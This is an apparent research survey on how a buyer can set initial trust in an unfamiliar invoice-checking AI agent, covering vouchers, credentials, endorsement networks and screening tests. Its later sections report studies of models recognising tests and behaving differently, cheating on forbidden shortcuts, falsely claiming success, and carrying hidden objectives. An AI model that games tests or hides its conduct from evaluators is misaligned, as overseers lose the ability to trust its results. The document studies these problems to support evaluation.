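A small, unknown operator can avoid being judged by the low average for unknown operators if someone the purchasing agent already trusts vouches for it. Banks, auditors and former clients do this for human businesses. N has no record, but the voucher may have one that the purchasing agent can assess instead. How much this helps depends on what the voucher asserts.

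### Four things a voucher can assert

A voucher may assert any of the following about N:

1. Who runs it. A certificate authority, for example, may confirm that N's operator controls a certain web domain.
2. What it consists of. A hosting firm may sign a statement that N runs a particular version of a model with a particular prompt.
3. How it did in tests. A laboratory may sign a report that N checked 188 of 200 old invoices correctly.
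4. That the voucher will answer for it. A marketplace may promise to pay buyers, or accept a loss of its own standing, if N fails.

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* similarly distinguishes between participants, their authority and the records they leave, and holds that each needs its own kind of verification. The assertions also have to concern the same agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and the evidence of its past behaviour. A good test report is useless if the purchasing agent can't tell whether the tested system is the one now answering under N's name.

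Cryptography can supply very strong proof of the second assertion. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes "trusted computers", which can certify that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. Such a certificate would expose an operator that had secretly swapped N's model, but it would not show that the program reads invoices well. Similarly, oracles, the components that fetch outside data for such programs, can prove which website a figure came from but not that the figure is correct.

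The fourth assertion can change how much the company stands to lose, as well as its estimate of p. When a wrong check costs the company 90 euros, N needs a p above 0.9. If a marketplace promises to pay 80 euros for every wrong check, the loss falls to 10 euros and the threshold to 0.5, even if the marketplace knows nothing about N. The company gets this compensation only if it can prove that a check was wrong and the marketplace is able to pay.

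### From a proven identity to an estimate

Suppose that agents running a well-regarded checking model behave well 95% of the time. Anybody can claim to run that model, and 20% of those who claim it are impostors, whose agents behave well only 40% of the time. If N merely claims to run the model, its base rate is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84.

Proof that the claim is true would raise the base rate to 0.95, which would put N above a threshold of 0.9. The gain of 0.11 is the share of impostors (0.2) multiplied by the gap in conduct between them and genuine members (0.55). Attestation is therefore most useful where impostors are common and behave much worse than the members they imitate. Imperfect attestation can still be enough to clear the threshold. If every genuine member holds the credential and one impostor in ten also gets it, impostors make up only 2.4% of the holders, and the base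 rate is 0.94.

The 95% figure comes from the records of other agents, and without those records the proof would be of little use. If N proves that its operator is a company founded last month, the purchasing agent learns whom it could sue but has no record to connect with that company, so its estimate should hardly move. If the operator is one whose earlier agents averaged 0.6, the proof should lower the estimate. Operators with poor records therefore have a reason to withhold proof, and where honest operators can supply it easily, its absence should also lower the estimate.

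Language models can easily mistake proof of who made a claim for proof that the claim is true. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had an agent choose between two software packages, where one package's description included a false claim about the other, such as that its developers had stopped work on it. The agent chose the package with the false claim in all 72 pairs, and still chose it in 69 when that package also carried a valid signature. In half of its replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although the signature showed only who had published the package. The result doesn't hold for every purchasing agent, since the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across eight model releases.

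Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher has "standing" to make a claim. Under this rule, N's operator may describe N but may not announce that a rival checker has shut down. The check needs only the identities of the speaker and the subject, so it works without settling whether the claim is true. It therefore can't help much with initial trust in N, since an operator always has standing to praise its own agent, even if the praise is false.

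### Roles and references in FIRE

Researchers in computational trust studied vouching well before LLM agents existed. FIRE, a model that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt published in 2006, combines a trustor's own experience and witness reports with two other sources of information that can help it judge a stranger.

The first is role-based trust. The trustor's owner writes rules for how an agent in a certain role is expected to behave and decides how much influence each rule should have. A rule might be that sellers usually deliver slightly lower quality than they promise, and the owner might give it little influence because they aren't sure of it. Such a rule resembles a base rate and a weight, both set by hand. Role-based trust becomes a form of vouching when someone else assigns the role, as when an accountants' association decides who counts as a member.

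FIRE's other source is certified reputation. After a job, an agent asks its client for a signed rating, keeps it, and shows it to later customers, much as a job applicant shows references. The customer doesn't have to find the earlier clients, and the signatures stop the agent from altering the ratings. This suits N if it has checked invoices elsewhere under a private contract and the client agreed to sign, but N has no ratings to show if it has never done a job.

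N also chooses which references to show. Suppose N has checked 50 invoices and got 30 right. It can present ten good ratings and leave out the rest. A purchasing agent that started from a flat prior and took those ten as N's whole record would put its trust at 11/12, or 0.92, although N's success rate is 0.6. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt expected agents to select ratings this way, and gave certified reputation the lowest weight of the four sources in their experiments. A lower weight reduces the damage, but the ratings are still biased. A public count of N's jobs would be a better remedy, because the purchasing agent could see that 40 ratings were missing.

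### What cards, credentials and registries establish

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compared the ways in which current agent protocols establish trust and sorted them into six models. The models differ greatly in what they offer an agent on its first day:

| Model | What trust rests on | What N could offer before its first job |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | A complete description, true or false |
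| Brief | Signed credentials | Credentials about its operator, make-up or tests |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence about code or results | Proof of which program it runs |
| Stake | Money the agent forfeits for misconduct | A deposit |
| Reputation | Feedback from others | Nothing |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | Nothing, since the buyer sets the limits |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single trust model is enough. They would require proof or stakes for high-impact actions and use credentials for identity and discovery. That seems sensible, though they based it on comparing designs, not testing them. Their Brief category is too wide, since it includes credentials that agents issue to themselves. A self-issued credential proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but it is no better evidence of N's ability than an unsigned description.

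Agent cards are the standard example of the Claim model. They are part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 to let agents find and message one another. A card lists an agent's skills and how to call them. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that the card has no field for how often the agent is right, what evidence supports the claim, or when to check it again. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish identical cards, and A2A assigns no starting trust to either.

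Credentials need an identifier to attach to. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder controls with a cryptographic key, in many cases without a central registrar. The World Wide Web Consortium made DIDs a standard in 2022 and approved version 2.0 of its companion standard, Verifiable Credentials, in 2025. An issuer, such as a testing laboratory, creates a credential by signing a statement about N's identifier, and N's operator stores it. When N presents the credential, the purchasing agent checks that the issuer's signature is valid, that N holds the key for the identifier, and that the credential hasn't expired or been revoked.

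These standards specify how to carry a statement and leave its content to the issuer. As Xiong and colleagues put it, DIDs establish identity, not behavioural reputation, so N's starting trust depends on what the credential asserts and who issued it. Hu and Rong warn that credentials can outlast the good behaviour they describe, and that buyers may rely on them for things they don't cover, such as taking a certificate for secure data storage as reassurance about invoice checking. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) note in *NostrAgent* that the simplest type of DID has no way to change keys, so an honest operator whose key leaks would have to start again as a newcomer under a new identifier.

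Registries can check identity before they list an agent. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype modelled on the internet's domain name system. A central root approves registries, and each registry confirms that an applicant controls the domain or key it names. Buyers can choose among three levels of authentication. The basic level checks the agent's certificates and opens a secure connection. The next adds a transparency log, a public record that registries can add to but nobody can alter unnoticed. The highest also confirms that the certificate's key matches the agent's domain records.

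None of these levels covers how an agent behaves. The prototype registers an agent in 58 milliseconds on average, too fast to test whether it can read an invoice. The log might still help indirectly. If N's operator registered all its agents under one domain, the purchasing agent could find the others there and ask how they had performed.

### A starting score in the AGTP draft

Few proposals state a starting value for new agents. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) gives one for AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents. Hood submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anybody may submit a draft, and the IETF has not adopted this one. Hood calls the October 2026 version an early working draft with several placeholders.

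The draft assesses an agent's identity and behaviour separately. An agent reaches Tier 1 if its operator proves control of a domain, enters the agent's registration in a transparency log, or proves control of both a domain and a blockchain address. Tier 2 is for agents whose operators merely state which organisation they belong to. These agents carry a warning, and without a further certificate they may only query documents and knowledge bases. Tier 3 is for experiments. A trust score between 0 and 1 describes behaviour, and new agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60. A Tier 2 agent can score higher than a Tier 1 agent, for example 0.85 against 0.30.

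Under this scheme, proving who runs N would take it to Tier 1 but leave its score near 0.5. Separating identity from conduct is the right principle, but the scheme doesn't fully follow it. One suggested component of the score, "provenance", includes how the operator verified its identity, so identity can still raise a score that should describe conduct. The score also has no prior strength. N on its first day and an agent that failed half of its last thousand jobs could both score 0.50, and a buyer could tell them apart only if the issuer published the score's components. Hood recommends that buyers accept a score for financial transactions only if it is at most 30 seconds old, but N's score could meet that limit with almost no evidence behind it.

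Hood's draft also advises issuers to give self-attested properties no weight, which would exclude most of an agent card's contents. Another IETF draft, on agent identity, covers which agent performed an action, whether it had authority to do so, and whether others can verify the evidence, but an agent could pass all three checks while approving a forged invoice.

### Trust passed along endorsements

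The purchasing agent may not know anyone who has dealt with N, but it may know someone who knows someone who has. Larsen and Moghaddam's NostrAgent, a prototype identity system for agents, lets agents publish signed attestations about one another and calculates support for a stranger from the resulting network:

support = 1 − ∏(1 − d^|p| · ∏w).

Here p is a path of endorsements from the trustor to the newcomer, |p| is the number of steps in it, w is the strength of each endorsement, and d is the discount for each step. The inner product multiplies the strengths along one path, and the outer product runs over all paths. The formula treats each path's discounted strength as the chance that the path is sound, and gives the chance that at least one is.

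Suppose d is 0.5, the purchasing agent endorses a supplier at 0.9, and the supplier endorses N at 0.8. That path gives 0.25 × 0.72, or 0.18. A second path of the same strength through a different supplier raises the total to 1 − 0.82², or 0.33. This is reasonable if the two suppliers formed their opinions separately. If the second copied the first, both paths rest on one endorser and the real support is 0.18, but the formula still gives 0.33.

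An endorser can exploit this. Suppose the first supplier creates ten extra identities, endorses each at 1, and has each endorse N at 1. Each path then has three steps and a strength of 0.125 × 0.9, or about 0.11, and together the ten give N support of 0.70. A direct endorsement of N by the supplier at 1 would have given 0.23. Larsen and Moghaddam rely on a cost for each identity to discourage this. Counting all paths through the same first endorser as one piece of evidence would also help, though it couldn't detect two apparently separate suppliers with the same owner.

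The resulting support score is not a probability of good conduct. An agent with no endorsements gets 0, so reading the score as a probability would treat every true newcomer as certain to fail. To turn support into initial trust, the purchasing agent would have to look up how often agents with similar support had gone on to do well.

The strengths can also mix two kinds of trust. *ERC-8107*, a proposed Ethereum standard for networks of endorsements, separates trust in an agent's fitness to take part in a job from trust in its judgement of other agents. The supplier may know nothing about invoice checkers even if it delivers excellent paper. Only the last step of a path should concern ability at the job, and the earlier steps should concern judgement.

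### Making endorsers answer for newcomers

An endorser who loses nothing by being wrong can endorse everybody. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, designed a reputation model, RepuLink, that sets a newcomer's reputation from its endorsers' reputations and later penalises or rewards them for its conduct. The starting value is

newcomer's reputation = (1 − α) · Σ(endorser's share × endorser's reputation).

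The parameter α is the weight that the model gives to feedback from dealings, with the rest going to endorsements. An endorser's share is its confidence in the newcomer divided by its total confidence in everyone it endorses. If α is 0.5 and an endorser with a reputation of 0.10 endorses only N, then N starts at 0.05. If the endorser backs four others equally, N starts at 0.01. (The model then rescales all reputations so that they add up to 1, which makes them measures of relative standing and not probabilities.)

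Dividing by the total stops endorsers from creating reputation by endorsing more agents, but it also makes a weak endorsement count as much as a strong one when the endorser backs only N. The endorser's share is almost 1 whether its confidence is 1 or 0.1.

If N then behaves badly, RepuLink penalises N's endorsers, their endorsers and so on, discounting the penalty by a factor γ at each step. Suppose γ is 0.5, each endorser backs only one agent, and N's negative feedback produces a penalty signal of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. N's endorser loses 0.30, and whoever endorsed that endorser loses 0.15. Good feedback produces rewards in the same way. When Wu and Konstantinidis studied the two mechanisms separately, rewards reordered the rankings extensively, while penalties made narrower corrections.

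Both signals depend on total feedback, not the success rate, and both level off near 1. Once a busy agent has collected plenty of both praise and complaints, its endorsers' rewards and penalties roughly cancel, whether it succeeds 95% or 60% of the time. Endorsers are therefore held responsible mainly for an agent's early conduct. That suits a model of initial trust fairly well, but it would miss an operator that behaved well at first and cheated later.

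Wu and Konstantinidis report that RepuLink outperformed five other trust models on real-world data. In a cold-start test, they also checked whether newcomers with reputable endorsers start with high scores and those with disreputable endorsers start with low ones, but the formula largely guarantees that result. It matters more to the purchasing agent whether the well-endorsed newcomers later did better work, and a high starting score alone is not evidence that they did.

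A penalty can make an endorsement informative even when the endorser gives no reasons. Suppose endorsing an agent earns the endorser 20 euros in fees or goodwill, and costs it 100 euros if the agent turns out badly. Endorsing pays only if the expected penalty is below 20 euros, so the endorser must think the agent is more than 80% likely to turn out well. If N's operator secretly pays the endorser another 40 euros, endorsing pays whenever that chance is above 40%. The purchasing agent therefore needs some idea of what endorsers stand to gain, which is usually harder to find out than the penalty.

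Dogah (2026) proposes a similar rule in *Traxia*, a design for a system in which AI agents publish research. Those who vouched for work that reviewers later found to be inflated would lose reputation. The staking mechanism is only a proposal, so it provides no evidence on how those who vouch respond to such a penalty.

### Who vouches for the voucher?

If the purchasing agent can't trust N until someone vouches for it, it seems to need someone else to vouch for that party, and so on without end. The worry is also practical, since attackers have compromised certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, and browsers went on accepting those authorities' certificates. Mittal gives three replies to the objection as it applies to attesters, parties that test agents and sign the results.

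The first is to replace authority with evidence that others can reproduce. An attester should publish which public test it ran, the random seed, and a signed transcript of the results, so that anyone who doubts the report can run the test again. Mittal models this on Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates in public logs so that improper ones come to light. This works well against invented results but, as Mittal concedes, much less well against a biased choice of test, because an attester who picks easy invoices will get the same flattering result every time. Reproduction also requires access to the same version of N, and N's operator may have changed the prompt since. If nobody can easily repeat the test, the buyer still has to take the attester's word.

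Mittal's second reply is that attestation is useful but not essential. One careful test can serve many buyers, but a buyer who trusts no attester can still test agents itself. On this view, a corrupt attester only leaves buyers to do their own testing. That is true only of buyers who know that the attester is corrupt. Suppose an attester falsely rates N at 0.95 when N's true success rate is 0.4, and the purchasing agent gives the rating a prior strength of 20. The company gains 10 euros on each invoice where N succeeds and loses 10 euros on each where it fails. If N's results follow its true rate, the purchasing agent's estimate takes about 90 invoices to fall below the threshold of 0.5, at an average loss of 2 euros each. The company ends up about 180 euros worse off than if it had never heard of the attester and had not used N. With a prior strength of 2, the estimate would fall below the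 threshold after about nine invoices.

His third reply is to make corruption expensive. An attester could post a bond that goes to a harmed buyer if an audit shows that the attester inflated a result. Buyers could also consult several attesters and compare each one's predictions with what happened. A bond deters only if it is large enough for the number of buyers who rely on it. A bond of 10,000 euros is ample for one company that might lose 90 euros, but too small if a thousand companies lose 90,000 euros between them. Buyers must also trust whoever carries out the audit and rules on the result. Mittal admits that an operator and an attester can profit from colluding until buyers have seen enough outcomes to notice.

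Comparing predictions with outcomes stops the regress. Suppose the company has used 40 agents approved by one laboratory, and 36 of them worked well. Starting from a flat prior, the chance that the next approved agent will work well is 37/42, or 0.88. The company doesn't need anyone to vouch for the laboratory, because "approved by this laboratory" is now a feature with a record, like a model or an operator. Hume would have accepted testimony on these terms. But a new attester has no such record and is in the same position as N. Buyers will therefore tend to stay with established attesters, and a few of those attesters may come to decide which newcomers get work.

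### Vouching within one organisation, across a federation and in the open

How well any of this works depends on who can enforce it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by the minimum common governance that interacting agents can count on. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, but their incentives may conflict. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The deploying organisation is less able to apply the controls in each successive setting.

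If the company had built N itself, it would hardly need outside vouchers. Once N proved its identity, the company could read its prompt, check which model it runs, and look up the record of the company's other agents built on that model. A statement that N belongs to the accounts department might even be enough, provided outsiders couldn't make the same statement.

In a federation, such as a marketplace that several firms run together, the company can no longer inspect N, but the members can agree on who may issue credentials and on the penalty for issuing a false one. They can require operators to use one identity for all their agents, and they can expel a member that vouches dishonestly. Bonds and penalties for endorsers seem most likely to work here, because somebody has the power to collect them. But the members also compete, and may be lenient with agents that bring them business.

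N came from an open register, where no authority can compel its operator to prove anything or penalise an endorser for a bad endorsement. The purchasing agent can therefore rely only on endorsers whose earlier judgements it can check against results, and N may have no such endorsers. In that case, N's operator could seek admission to a federation the company belongs to, or the company could test N itself.

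## Testing an agent before relying on it

The company can send N some old invoices whose errors its staff have already found and compare N's answers with the staff's. It loses nothing if N is wrong. Economists call this kind of test screening when it is harder for a poor agent to pass than for a good one.

### Whether a test sets trust or updates it

Suppose N checks 20 old invoices and gets every one right. On one view, this is ordinary evidence about N, because the results are N's own and Bayes' rule applies to tests in the same way as to jobs. With a base rate of 0.8 and a prior strength of 2, the 20 successes raise the estimate from 0.80 to 21.6/22, or 0.98.

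On the opposite view, the test is part of setting initial trust. The company hasn't relied on N yet, it chose the tasks, and N's operator may have known they were a test. More importantly, N's answers can't support the assumption that N will behave the same way in real work, because they would look the same if N did well only in tests. The company has to support that assumption with how it built the test, or with the record of other agents it tested and then used.

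The purchasing agent does apply the updating rule, but what it updates is an estimate of N's conduct under test. The result counts towards initial trust only as far as conduct under test predicts conduct in use. Let k be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise the test is uninformative and the base rate stands. Initial trust in N is then

0.98k + 0.80(1 − k),

which is 0.96 if k is 0.9 and 0.89 if k is 0.5. With k at 0.5, even an endless run of correct answers couldn't raise trust above 0.90. Beyond a certain length, the company gains more from making the test realistic than from making it longer.

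### Why claims alone can't separate good agents from bad

Mittal uses a model of a market to explain why buyers need tests. Each provider knows whether it is reliable, but buyers see only advertisements. These are "cheap talk", meaning that they cost nothing and nobody checks them, so buyers can only treat every provider as average. If half of the providers succeed on 92% of tasks and half on 55%, a buyer should expect 73.5% from each. A provider that pays for a better model then earns no more than one that doesn't, so providers stop paying and the success rate across the market falls to 55%. In 1970, George Akerlof described a similar decline in the market for used cars.

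A test can stop the decline if it costs unreliable providers enough. Let g be what a provider gains when buyers think it reliable instead of unreliable, h what passing the test costs a reliable provider, and c the extra that passing costs an unreliable one. Mittal proves that the test can separate the two types exactly when

h ≤ g and c > g − h.

Passing must be worth the cost for a reliable provider but not for an unreliable one. If reliable providers pass for free, the cost c of sustaining a false claim must exceed the gain g from it. Suppose a reputation for reliability is worth 500 euros to N's operator, and a test costs 50 euros to pass honestly and 300 euros to pass by hiring somebody to check the invoices. A poor operator still gains 200 euros by cheating, so the test doesn't separate poor operators from reliable ones.

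Even when the condition holds, the market could stay where nobody takes the test and buyers ignore anyone who does. Mittal rules this out with a standard refinement from game theory, which assumes that buyers who see an unexpected pass attribute it to the type of provider that would profit from passing.

The paper is theoretical. Its proofs assume two types of provider, buyers who reward perceived reliability, free and unverified advertising, a test that costs more to fake than to pass honestly, rational players, and risk-neutral providers. They also require tasks with checkable answers. Mittal's simulation did not use a language model, and the 92% and 55% were inputs. False claims collapsed in the simulation once c exceeded g, which shows only that the program behaves as the proofs predict.

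Mittal considers the characteristic failure of such markets to be an agent that is confidently and sincerely wrong, which fits badly with the assumption that providers know their own reliability. A penalty can't deter an operator who doesn't know that N is unreliable, but both sides would learn this from a test.

Faking may also be very cheap for an LLM agent, because N's operator could run a better model only during the test. If that model costs 5 cents more per invoice, 300 test invoices cost the operator 15 euros, and going back to the cheap model for 10,000 real invoices saves 500 euros. Only the saving grows with the size of the contract, so a single test at the start can't show which operators competing for large contracts are faking. The company could raise the cost of faking by continuing to slip invoices with known answers into N's real work.

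### How many correct answers are enough

In Mittal's model, luck plays no part in passing. In a real test, a poor agent may pass because the test was short. If N fails on a share f of invoices, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean result. (This is not the probability that N is good, which also depends on the prior.)

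After twenty correct checks, N's failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so twenty aren't enough to show that N meets a threshold of 0.9, but thirty would be. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1% takes about 300 checks, all correct. One mistake in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Good agents often fail such a standard too. One that gets only 0.5% of invoices wrong has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 300. A company would do better to run a longer test and allow a few mistakes.

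The bound is far too loose when one failure is very costly. Suppose N earns the company 10 euros per correct check, but a forged invoice that N misses costs 50,000 euros. By Coleman's rule, the chance of such a miss must be below 10/50,010 per invoice, or 0.02%. Showing this with randomly chosen invoices would take about 15,000 trials without a miss. With 300 trials the bound is 1%, so the average loss could still be as high as 500 euros per invoice.

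Planting forgeries in the test makes the task much easier. Suppose one invoice in a thousand is forged. A random sample of 300 then has only a 26% chance of containing a forgery, so N could pass without seeing one. To keep the overall rate of costly misses below 0.02%, N has to miss fewer than 20% of forgeries, and catching all 15 of 15 planted forgeries is enough to show that. But the planted forgeries have to resemble the ones criminals will send, and the company's files won't include new kinds of forgery.

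The arithmetic also requires the trials to be independent. If N's errors depend mainly on the layout, 300 invoices in the same three layouts might provide little more evidence than three invoices, one in each layout.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an early measurement of this effect, which OpenAI and the safety research company Apollo Research published in September 2025. Special training cut covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised the tests, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced misbehaviour, so part of the improvement may have existed only in tests.

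Newer results show that recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published on November 3, 2026. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

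The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought they should resist malicious instructions, which called for the opposite behaviour. This doesn't prove that the guess caused the result, since a model that pays attention to a warning may be more likely both to respect it and to guess the purpose. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match tests to real sessions only approximately, so some of the gap between the two may come from harder tasks in the tests.

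*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, describes a trial of two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. Cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings, which come from a couple of days' work, very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, so its honesty in obvious traps was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

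A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. A fall in stated awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model notices tests less often. Forkast, a trade news site, reports such a fall in Apollo's tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

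An agent's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the agent's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict, but a buyer can't assume that either result holds for N.

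The gap between an agent's performance in a test and at work depends on how well it can distinguish the two and how much its behavior changes when it classifies a task as a test. Suppose N catches 98% of errors in invoices it classifies as tests and 90% in the rest, and that it classifies 80% of test invoices and 10% of real ones as tests. It will catch 96.4% of errors in the test and 90.8% at work. The gap of 5.6 points is the difference in classification rates (0.7) times the difference in catch rates (0.08). If test invoices look exactly like real ones, there is no such gap, even if N behaves very differently when it classifies an invoice as a test.

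An invoice test is easier to disguise than most safety tests because the company has thousands of real invoices to use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, gives some support for using real invoices. When OpenAI replayed real conversations to a new model, the model suspected a test about as often as models do in actual use, and far less often than in traditional tests. But Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can still reveal the replay. An invoice dated 2023 in a ledger that ends last week might also reveal a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides software that measures how easily models recognise a given test, so a company could try a draft on several models before sending it to N.

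A test disguised from the model can still mislead if the operator can spot it. N's operator might send every new client's first 50 invoices to a better model or a person. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. The best protection is probably to keep the operator from knowing when testing ends.

### Scores that change from one run to the next

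A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so N may pass a test today and fail it tomorrow. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured this on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They ran five agents five times each on 50 tasks and sorted the scores into three bands: pass, partial and fail. The share of tasks whose scores changed band between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This measure is also unstable, since a separate set of repeats on 87 tasks with the same Sonnet configuration gave 25.3%. In that set, Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

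When tasks were repeated, scores tended to fall on those the agent had originally passed and rise on those it had failed. Averaged over all tasks, the changes nearly cancelled out. So instability need not bias an estimate of N's average success if the company tests N on many different invoices, because the average already includes good and bad luck. The company can be misled if it relies on a few results or picks the agent with the highest score. Suppose ten checkers each have a success rate of 0.9, and the company gives each of them 20 invoices. There is a 73% chance that at least one will get a perfect score, and the company may then pay extra for an agent that is no better than the rest.

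Even a stable pass can be weak evidence of an agent's ability. Sediqin and colleagues checked whether the benchmark's own grader reproduced the score, whether the agent left traceable work showing that it had computed its answer, and whether it had falsely claimed success. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared these checks and also stayed in one band. The standard also fails passes whose grader the researchers couldn't rerun, but excluding those raises the share only to 25.7%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) met the standard, and instability was the most common reason for failing it.

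Agents differed most in how often their passes had traceable computation behind them. The researchers found none behind 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passes, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5. An invoice test can also reward an agent for skipping the work. If 95% of the company's old invoices contain no errors, an agent that approves everything without reading it will score 95%. The company should therefore count the errors N catches and its false alarms separately, and ask N to identify the incorrect line.

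### Where in a session the test falls

An agent's conduct can also depend on what it did earlier in the same session. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) use "cold start" to mean the beginning of a session, so even an agent with a long record has a cold start whenever a client opens a new session. They built a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, such as financial fraud or unauthorised access, in 16 simulated settings that include banking, email and file management. Each request came after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks, which the agent carried out with real tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent did, or intended to do, anything harmful. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, three times each. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely.

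| Model | As first task | After 5 ordinary tasks | After 20 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 53.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 57.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.1 | 74.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 62.8 | 67.4 |
| Gemma4-4B | 61.8 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 82.9 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

Every model was 9 to 52 points safer after 20 tasks than at the start. The effect also appeared on two existing safety benchmarks, with average gains of 23 points on AgentHarm and 8 on Agent Safety Bench. A safety instruction in the system prompt made the agents safer at every point in the session, but they were still less safe at the start than after 20 tasks.

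To find the cause, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the earlier conversation. Safety still rose when they replaced the agent's replies with random text but kept the ordinary requests. It generally rose less when they replaced the requests and kept the replies. They suggest that a series of ordinary requests puts the model into the role of an agent, and that the model then adopts the caution the role calls for. The experiments don't test this hypothesis directly.

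How N's test is arranged matters as much as how long it is. If the company ran one long session and put the suspicious requests at the end, an agent like Llama-3.3-70B would handle about 62% of them safely. If the company then opened a new session for each real invoice, that figure would fall to about 24%. The test sessions should therefore match the working sessions. Alternatively, the company could start each session with five to ten ordinary tasks and keep them in the conversation, as Sun and colleagues recommend.

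The gap seems to be more in willingness than in ability. On two benchmarks of ordinary tool use, 20 earlier tasks changed the models' scores by between −4 and +8 points, so the result of testing how accurately N reads invoices may not depend much on how many tasks come before the test. The study covers harmful requests from the user, but the greater risk to N is probably text that a supplier has hidden in an invoice. It includes no closed models, partly because of cost and partly because providers' filters would have blocked some requests. The larger models in the Llama and Gemma families had smaller gaps, so the strongest current models might have little or no gap.

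### What inspecting a model can add

A trustor with access to N's weights, internal activity and training data can look for faults that N doesn't show in a test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without knowing what the goal was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, didn't. The experiment was small, with one model and four teams, but it compares fairly directly a trustor who has this access with one who can only prompt the model.

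Inspection can also show whether recognising a test affects what a model does. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of behavioural tests using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without one, readers of the audit have reason to trust the test results less but cannot tell whether the model is better or worse than it looked.

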